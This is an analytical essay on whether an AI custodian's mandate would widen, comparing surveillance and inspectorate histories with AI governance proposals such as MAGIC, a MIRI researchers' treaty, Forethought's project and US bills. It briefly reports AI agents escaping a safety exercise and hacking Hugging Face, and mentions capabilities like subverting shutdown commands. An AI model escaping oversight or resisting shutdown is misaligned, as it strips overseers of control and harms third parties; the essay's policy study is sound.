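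Separating inspection from enforcement has a better record. The nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates still leave punishment to governments. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and has remained an investigator since Congress made it fully independent in the 1970s. In 1996, however, Congress expanded its work to include coordinating help for the families of air crash victims. Separation also does not stop agencies from sharing information. The NSA, for example, searched telegrams for names that the FBI and others supplied.

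### Britain's surveillance act

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 regulated covert surveillance that public bodies were already carrying out, so that the surveillance would comply with human rights law. The original text listed local authorities among the bodies that could secretly watch people in public places, for purposes that included preventing crime, protecting public health and collecting taxes. Councils could not tap telephones. The text does not support the common description of the act as an anti-terrorism law that councils turned on ordinary people.

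Ministers could extend the act by order, without a new act. In 2002 the home secretary, David Blunkett, proposed to let councils and many other bodies obtain records of people's communications. He withdrew the plan after a public outcry, but in 2003 Parliament approved a narrower version that gave councils access to details such as the names of telephone subscribers. The orders also allowed councils to use covert surveillance only to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder.

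In 2008 Poole Borough Council used the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 to secretly watch a family for about three weeks and check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. Other councils used the act against dog fouling and littering. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, counted 8,575 uses by 372 councils over two years in *The Grim RIPA* (2010). That averages about one operation a month for each council, so most were not watching residents constantly, though the count does not show how many cases were trivial.

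The family in Poole learned of the surveillance and complained to a special tribunal, which ruled in 2010 that it was unlawful because it had no proper purpose under the act and was disproportionate. Publicity had more effect than a single ruling could. The coalition government that took office that year had promised to stop such uses of the act, and Parliament passed the Protection of Freedoms Act in 2012.

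From November 2012, councils in England and Wales needed a magistrate's approval before using these powers. They could use covert surveillance only for offences that carried a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison, or for sales of alcohol and tobacco to children. Recorded use fell, but it had already begun to fall, probably because of bad publicity and tighter budgets.

The restrictions had a gap because the act gives legal protection to surveillance that officials authorise under it but does not make all other surveillance illegal. A council investigating a minor offence could therefore still watch someone without using the scheme or getting a magistrate's approval, though it risked a challenge under human rights law. Ministers also kept the power to add bodies to the successor rules on communications records, and in 2020 they added five, including the Pensions Regulator.

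The British case supports the drafting view better than section 702 does. A precise threshold and outside approval narrowed a power that officials were using widely. But Parliament acted only after people had discovered the surveillance and complained, and councils were much weaker opponents than a national intelligence agency would have been.

### The devices compared

None of these legal limits can stop a legislature from widening a mandate, and most do little to restrict voluntary agreements like the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

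| Device | Route of widening it blocks | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Temporary powers becoming permanent by default | Congress kept renewing section 215 and used the 2024 deadline to enlarge section 702. Old court orders outlast the expiry date |
| Judicial review | Reinterpretation | Few targets of secret surveillance can sue, rulings take years, and Congress can rewrite the law afterwards |
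| Watchdogs | Reinterpretation and breaches that outsiders cannot see | They can rarely give orders, and the president can remove them |
| Closed list | Officials adding new subjects or targets themselves | Legislatures lengthen the list or abolish it |
| Budget cap | New work that needs public money | Officials find outside money, and regulators pass costs on to firms |
| Separate inspectors and enforcers | Inspectors gaining powers to punish | Inspectors take on new subjects and share information |
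| Outside approval for each use | Officials using existing powers on new people or trivial matters | Officials can act outside the scheme |

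## Whether an AI custodian's mandate would widen

Legal limits mostly restrain an agency, not the governments that wrote them. How easily an AI custodian's mandate could widen would therefore depend on who could change the mandate under its founding text, and several drafts of such a text now exist.

### What the proposals allow

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes that only one institution be allowed to train models using more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Narrow systems, such as those that detect fraud, would be exempt. The threshold is expected to fall as algorithms improve, but the proposal does not specify who would lower it and has no amendment procedure. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, describes an "exclusive mandate" backed by a global cap on computing. MAGIC would start with scientific tools, move on to general-purpose systems once they were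 safe enough, and distribute the wealth from automating much of the economy. Because the founders planned this expansion, it would not be mission creep, but it does mean the mandate is not narrow.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by MIRI researchers, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient.

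A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. If waiting would be a security risk, the body's director-general could change the thresholds or the limits on research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and either country could veto it. The council could also amend the treaty, which has no expiry date, by consensus. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and a country that withdrew would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

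Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded in the 1960s to run a shared satellite network. Members would need the project's approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and the project could change that threshold. Amendments and other major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty does not list changing the compute threshold as a major decision, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could apparently change it alone.

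The United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. Companies can buy some of the 23% of shares set aside for later members, but without votes. If companies bought all 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5% of the votes. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition. The omission is probably a slip, since Forethought warns that its specifics are almost certainly wrong, but negotiators in a hurry could make a similar one. The treaty is also temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

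Three American bills from 2026 differ even more in who could widen them. The narrowest is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department could raise but not lower the bill's thresholds.

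The bill also limits emergency powers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The commerce secretary could restrict a model for up to 90 days and could renew the order only after a new finding of danger. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. That rule might have prevented the June letter to Anthropic, unless Commerce had argued that it was concerned about exports rather than an imminent catastrophe.

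The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is much more open-ended. Every year the homeland security secretary would redefine which companies and systems it covers, using any factors the secretary considers relevant. It would initially cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have to be able to cut off any account that the secretary identified as posing a risk of "a violation of law", however minor. The secretary could order a cut-off only after a "covered incident", but that includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), mentions only systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

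In a summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their ban would therefore begin at roughly human level. A new cabinet department would monitor all frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and supervise the removal of any it found. A system could have either of these capabilities without being superintelligent, so the department's authority would extend well beyond the ban.

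| Proposal | What it would control | Who could widen it without an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | All advanced AI development | Unclear |
| MIRI researchers' treaty | Large training runs, chip clusters and some research | The technical body, if neither the United States nor China objects |
| Forethought's project | Very large training runs | The project, and perhaps the United States alone |
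| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risks from the largest models | Nobody can lower the thresholds |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to shut down large commercial systems | The homeland security secretary, every year |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human-level AI, with monitoring of all frontier systems | Unclear |

Only the FRONTIER Act is narrow in both subject and procedure for change, and it would create a regulator rather than a custodian. Forethought's project is the closest to a narrow custodian, but its limits are easy to change. An earlier American bill took a middle course, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems it covered, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

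### The argument for expecting a wider mandate

The institutional argument can be set out in six premises and a conclusion:

1. AI changes quickly, so somebody must have the power to revise what counts as dangerous.
2. The custodian will know more about the danger than the people who supervise it.
3. Its officials will suffer more for a missed catastrophe than for a needless restriction.
4. Shocks will lead politicians to create new powers, and the custodian will be a convenient place to put them.
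5. Other agencies will want the custodian's information and AI systems for their own purposes.
6. Powers will be harder to remove than to add.
7. The mandate would therefore probably widen, even if engineers could fully separate dangerous capabilities from the rest.

It is hard to dispute that a mandate based on computing would need revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² within about four years to cover the same capabilities, and in two and a half years a single H100 could do work that now takes 16. Largely for this reason, the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict research, so that its limits on computing could remain stable.

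When a custodian lowers a threshold to keep covering the same capability, its purpose stays the same but its authority extends to new people and firms. Outsiders could not tell whether it was keeping pace with the technology or expanding its mandate unless someone other than the custodian measured what the models could do. A definition based on harm, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, needs less revision, though officials still have to judge which models could cause enough harm to qualify.

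The custodian's information advantage would be large in a national system with classified tests, like the American review of 2026. It would be smaller under the MIRI researchers' treaty, because the technical body would have to share everything it learned with the American and Chinese governments, which would also do their own checks. Other countries and the public would still not be well informed.

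Lopsided blame widens an agency's mandate only if people blame the agency for harm outside its authority. They would probably blame an AI custodian for such harm. After a disaster involving a permitted model, few people would accept the excuse that the model fell just below a training threshold.

Shocks produce proposals quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act appeared days after OpenAI disclosed an "unprecedented" cyber incident, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement of the superintelligence ban cited an attack in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and the ban has not become law. The three bills would also give new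 powers to three different departments, so a custodian might have to compete for new work.

The best-supported claim is that other agencies would want what the custodian has, since so many of them sent the NSA names to search for. Under the MIRI researchers' treaty, countries would update a register of their large chip clusters every 90 days, and inspectors could interview AI researchers and track where they worked. Tax authorities, trade ministries and police forces could find uses for such records, and the two leading governments' intelligence services would receive them automatically.

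The weakest premise is that powers are hard to remove, because the American government gave up most of its controls on encryption, ended the bulk collection of phone records under section 215, and exempted 32 million companies from reporting their owners. A custodian could be harder to cut back than those programmes if its founders required unanimity. Under the MIRI researchers' treaty, for example, either the United States or China could block the removal of a restriction that both had approved.

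The argument therefore gives good reason to expect constant pressure to widen an AI custodian's mandate, and some widening over a few decades. It does not show that the mandate would keep growing or that the changes would be large.

### Whether separability matters

How cleanly engineers can separate capabilities makes a difference, although none of the six premises mentions it. A clear technical boundary would make it easier for courts and legislatures to see when a custodian had crossed it.

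Suppose the law gives a custodian authority only over models with an active virology module, like the ones Roland and colleagues built. A company that has removed the module can show a judge that its model is outside the custodian's authority. If the model's skill in virology is instead spread throughout the network, the custodian can make a case for controlling almost any capable model, and the judge has to choose between rival experts. Legislators checking whether the custodian is keeping to its mandate face the same difficulty. Keeping the skill in a cleanly separate module would also weaken the custodian's most respectable reason for expanding, that somebody could turn a permitted model into a prohibited one.

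These benefits depend on a public boundary and on someone having the right to sue. The NSA's threshold for covered models is precise enough for officials to apply, but it is secret, so outsiders cannot check it. A clear boundary also doesn't prevent the people entitled to change it from doing so. The 2022 limits on AI chips were precise, and the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote them a year later.

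Separability might even encourage lawmakers to widen the mandate. Roland and colleagues made one of their modules for a rare programming language, which shows that the method isn't limited to dangerous subjects. A government that could easily remove virology from a model could also ask for the removal of encryption, or of a banned political movement's writings. Companies now have a practical reason to resist such requests, because removing a subject tends to damage the rest of the model, but they would lose that reason if subjects could be separated better.

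Separability would probably make it harder for a custodian to exceed its mandate unnoticed, but easier for a government to extend the mandate openly. The first effect matters more in countries where courts can enforce the boundary, and the second matters more elsewhere.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes AGI as a "fundamentally general-purpose technology" that people will probably use mainly for commerce. A custodian of frontier AI would therefore learn something about almost every industry, whereas nuclear inspectors who examine centrifuges learn little about banks or schools. Politicians could also present almost any public problem as partly an AI problem, much as they already do with cybersecurity.

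AI also changes faster than the technologies that earlier agencies controlled. The chemical weapons inspectorate was still adding Cold War nerve agents to its list in 2019. An AI custodian might have to revise its thresholds every year, and each revision would be a chance to widen its mandate. If it classified its tests, as the American government did in 2026, few people could tell whether a revision was justified.

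The custodian might also hold the strongest AI systems itself, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material but has no nuclear weapons. MAGIC would own the most capable models in the world, and other parts of government would want to borrow them. Its officials could also use the models to write threat assessments or find legal arguments for a broader reading of the mandate. Forethought proposes giving every founding member's leaders a kill switch for the project's data centres, and splitting the encrypted models so that nobody could use them without the consent of two thirds of the founders. These measures would help if one government tried to seize the project, but not if most of the founders wanted to use it for something new.

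Some features of AI would make a custodian easier to restrain. It would restrict a few rich companies, which could afford to sue and lobby and, unlike the people on the NSA's watch lists, would know exactly what it had done to them. But these companies might prefer to stay on good terms with officials, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when the government asked. Forethought's project would also hire one or more companies to develop its AI, and they would profit if the project grew, like the suppliers in Niskanen's model.

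Political hostility to regulation is a restraint on wider mandates in the United States. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, and the president shortened the proposed review of new models before he signed the June order. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, but even that bill lets the regulator change its thresholds only to cover fewer companies. But attitudes could change quickly after a disaster, which is also when demands for a wider mandate would be strongest.

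Rivalry between states could be the best protection against mission creep, if the rivals have to agree to any change. The United States and China would each suspect that a wider mandate was meant to help the other, so a custodian they controlled jointly would probably keep a narrower mandate than one either government controlled alone. Other countries would have much less protection, because the MIRI researchers' treaty would let two governments change the obligations of all the others. By contrast, each member of the International Atomic Energy Agency could decide whether to accept the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol, and any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can block an amendment.

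A national AI custodian therefore seems more likely to outgrow its mandate than the nuclear and chemical inspectorates were, because it would have more uses for new powers and fewer governments to persuade. An international custodian might keep closer to its mandate, but only if the countries it restricted had a say in its rules.

### Small yearly chances over twenty years

Even a small yearly chance that the mandate widens adds up to a large chance over the life of an institution. If the chance is 2% every year, the mandate has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of staying narrow for 20 years, and so about a 33% chance of widening at least once. If the yearly chance is 5%, the chance of widening at least once in 20 years is about 64%.

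These rates are illustrative, but the lower one is close to the rate at which the task-specific organisations in Hooghe and colleagues' study added policy areas. That measure leaves out new powers within existing policy areas, so the overall rate of widening is probably higher.

If a widened mandate has a 10% chance each year of returning to its original limits, the chance that the mandate is wide in year 20 is 15% if the yearly chance of widening is 2%, and 32% if it is 5%. Each is about half the chance that the mandate has widened at some point in those 20 years.

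The yearly chance that the mandate widens would also vary. At a constant 2% a year, the chance of at least one widening over 20 years is 33%, and at 5% it is 64%. If two of those years brought a crisis, and the chance of widening in each of them was 20%, the totals would rise to 56% and 75%. A clear technical boundary might lower the yearly chance. If it halved the 2% and 5% rates, and there were no crisis years, the totals would fall to 18% and 40%.

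| Assumption | 2% in a normal year | 5% in a normal year |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate widens at least once in 20 years | 33% | 64% |
| Mandate is wide in year 20, with a 10% yearly chance of reversal | 15% | 32% |
| Mandate widens at least once, with two crisis years at 20% | 56% | 75% |
| Mandate widens at least once, with the yearly chance halved | 18% | 40% |

The calculation gives every expansion of the mandate equal weight and leaves out any effect of one expansion on the next. A first expansion could give a custodian the staff and information to seek another, or it could alarm opponents enough to prevent one.

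### Whether some widening is worth accepting

Critics of licensing can argue that the proposals themselves show how mandates would widen, since almost every draft assumes that its limits will have to change, and most let officials or a few governments change them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a confidential register of the most advanced models with no safety standards to meet, which is much milder than custody. Yet Hadfield expects the register's threshold to change, hopes the register will be the "seed crystal" for any later regulators, and notes that suspending a model's registration could quickly halt its use. If even a register could be used to shut down models, critics might say, a body with a monopoly on the strongest AI will not keep to a narrow mandate. A monopoly would also make the custodian's mistakes harder to detect, because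 no other developer could show that a restriction was unnecessary.

Hadfield's best reply is that expanding a mandate is not mission creep if the founders announce the expansion and make it depend on evidence. Governments know little about frontier models beyond what companies choose to tell them, so they can reasonably start by collecting information and add powers only if that information shows a need. This reply works better for a register than for a custodian, which would have drastic powers from its first day.

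Advocates of custody can also argue that a mandate can be too rigid. If a model needed 10²⁶ operations this year and algorithms improved threefold, a developer could match it next year with a third of the computing and fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The regulator could not lower the threshold, so the public would have to wait for Congress to do it. A custodian that could never widen its mandate would have the same problem with any danger its founders had not foreseen.

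Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that monitors chips and tracks researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They think governments could reduce the risk of abuse by sharing control, defining powers narrowly and being open about how they use them. They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

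Whether custody is worth some widening depends on how much harm the widening would do. Suppose that custody cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%, and that the custodian's mandate has a 64% chance of widening. If custody has no other drawbacks, it is worth having as long as the widening would do less than about 8% as much harm as the catastrophe. With a 33% chance of widening, the limit is about 15%.

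A custodian that also began to inspect medical chatbots would stay well within both limits, but one that helped a government hold power permanently might exceed both and could be nearly as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Critics and advocates can therefore agree about how often mandates widen and still disagree about custody, because they expect different kinds of widening. The historical cases are more useful for judging the milder kind, since none of those agencies controlled a technology that could keep its owners in power indefinitely.
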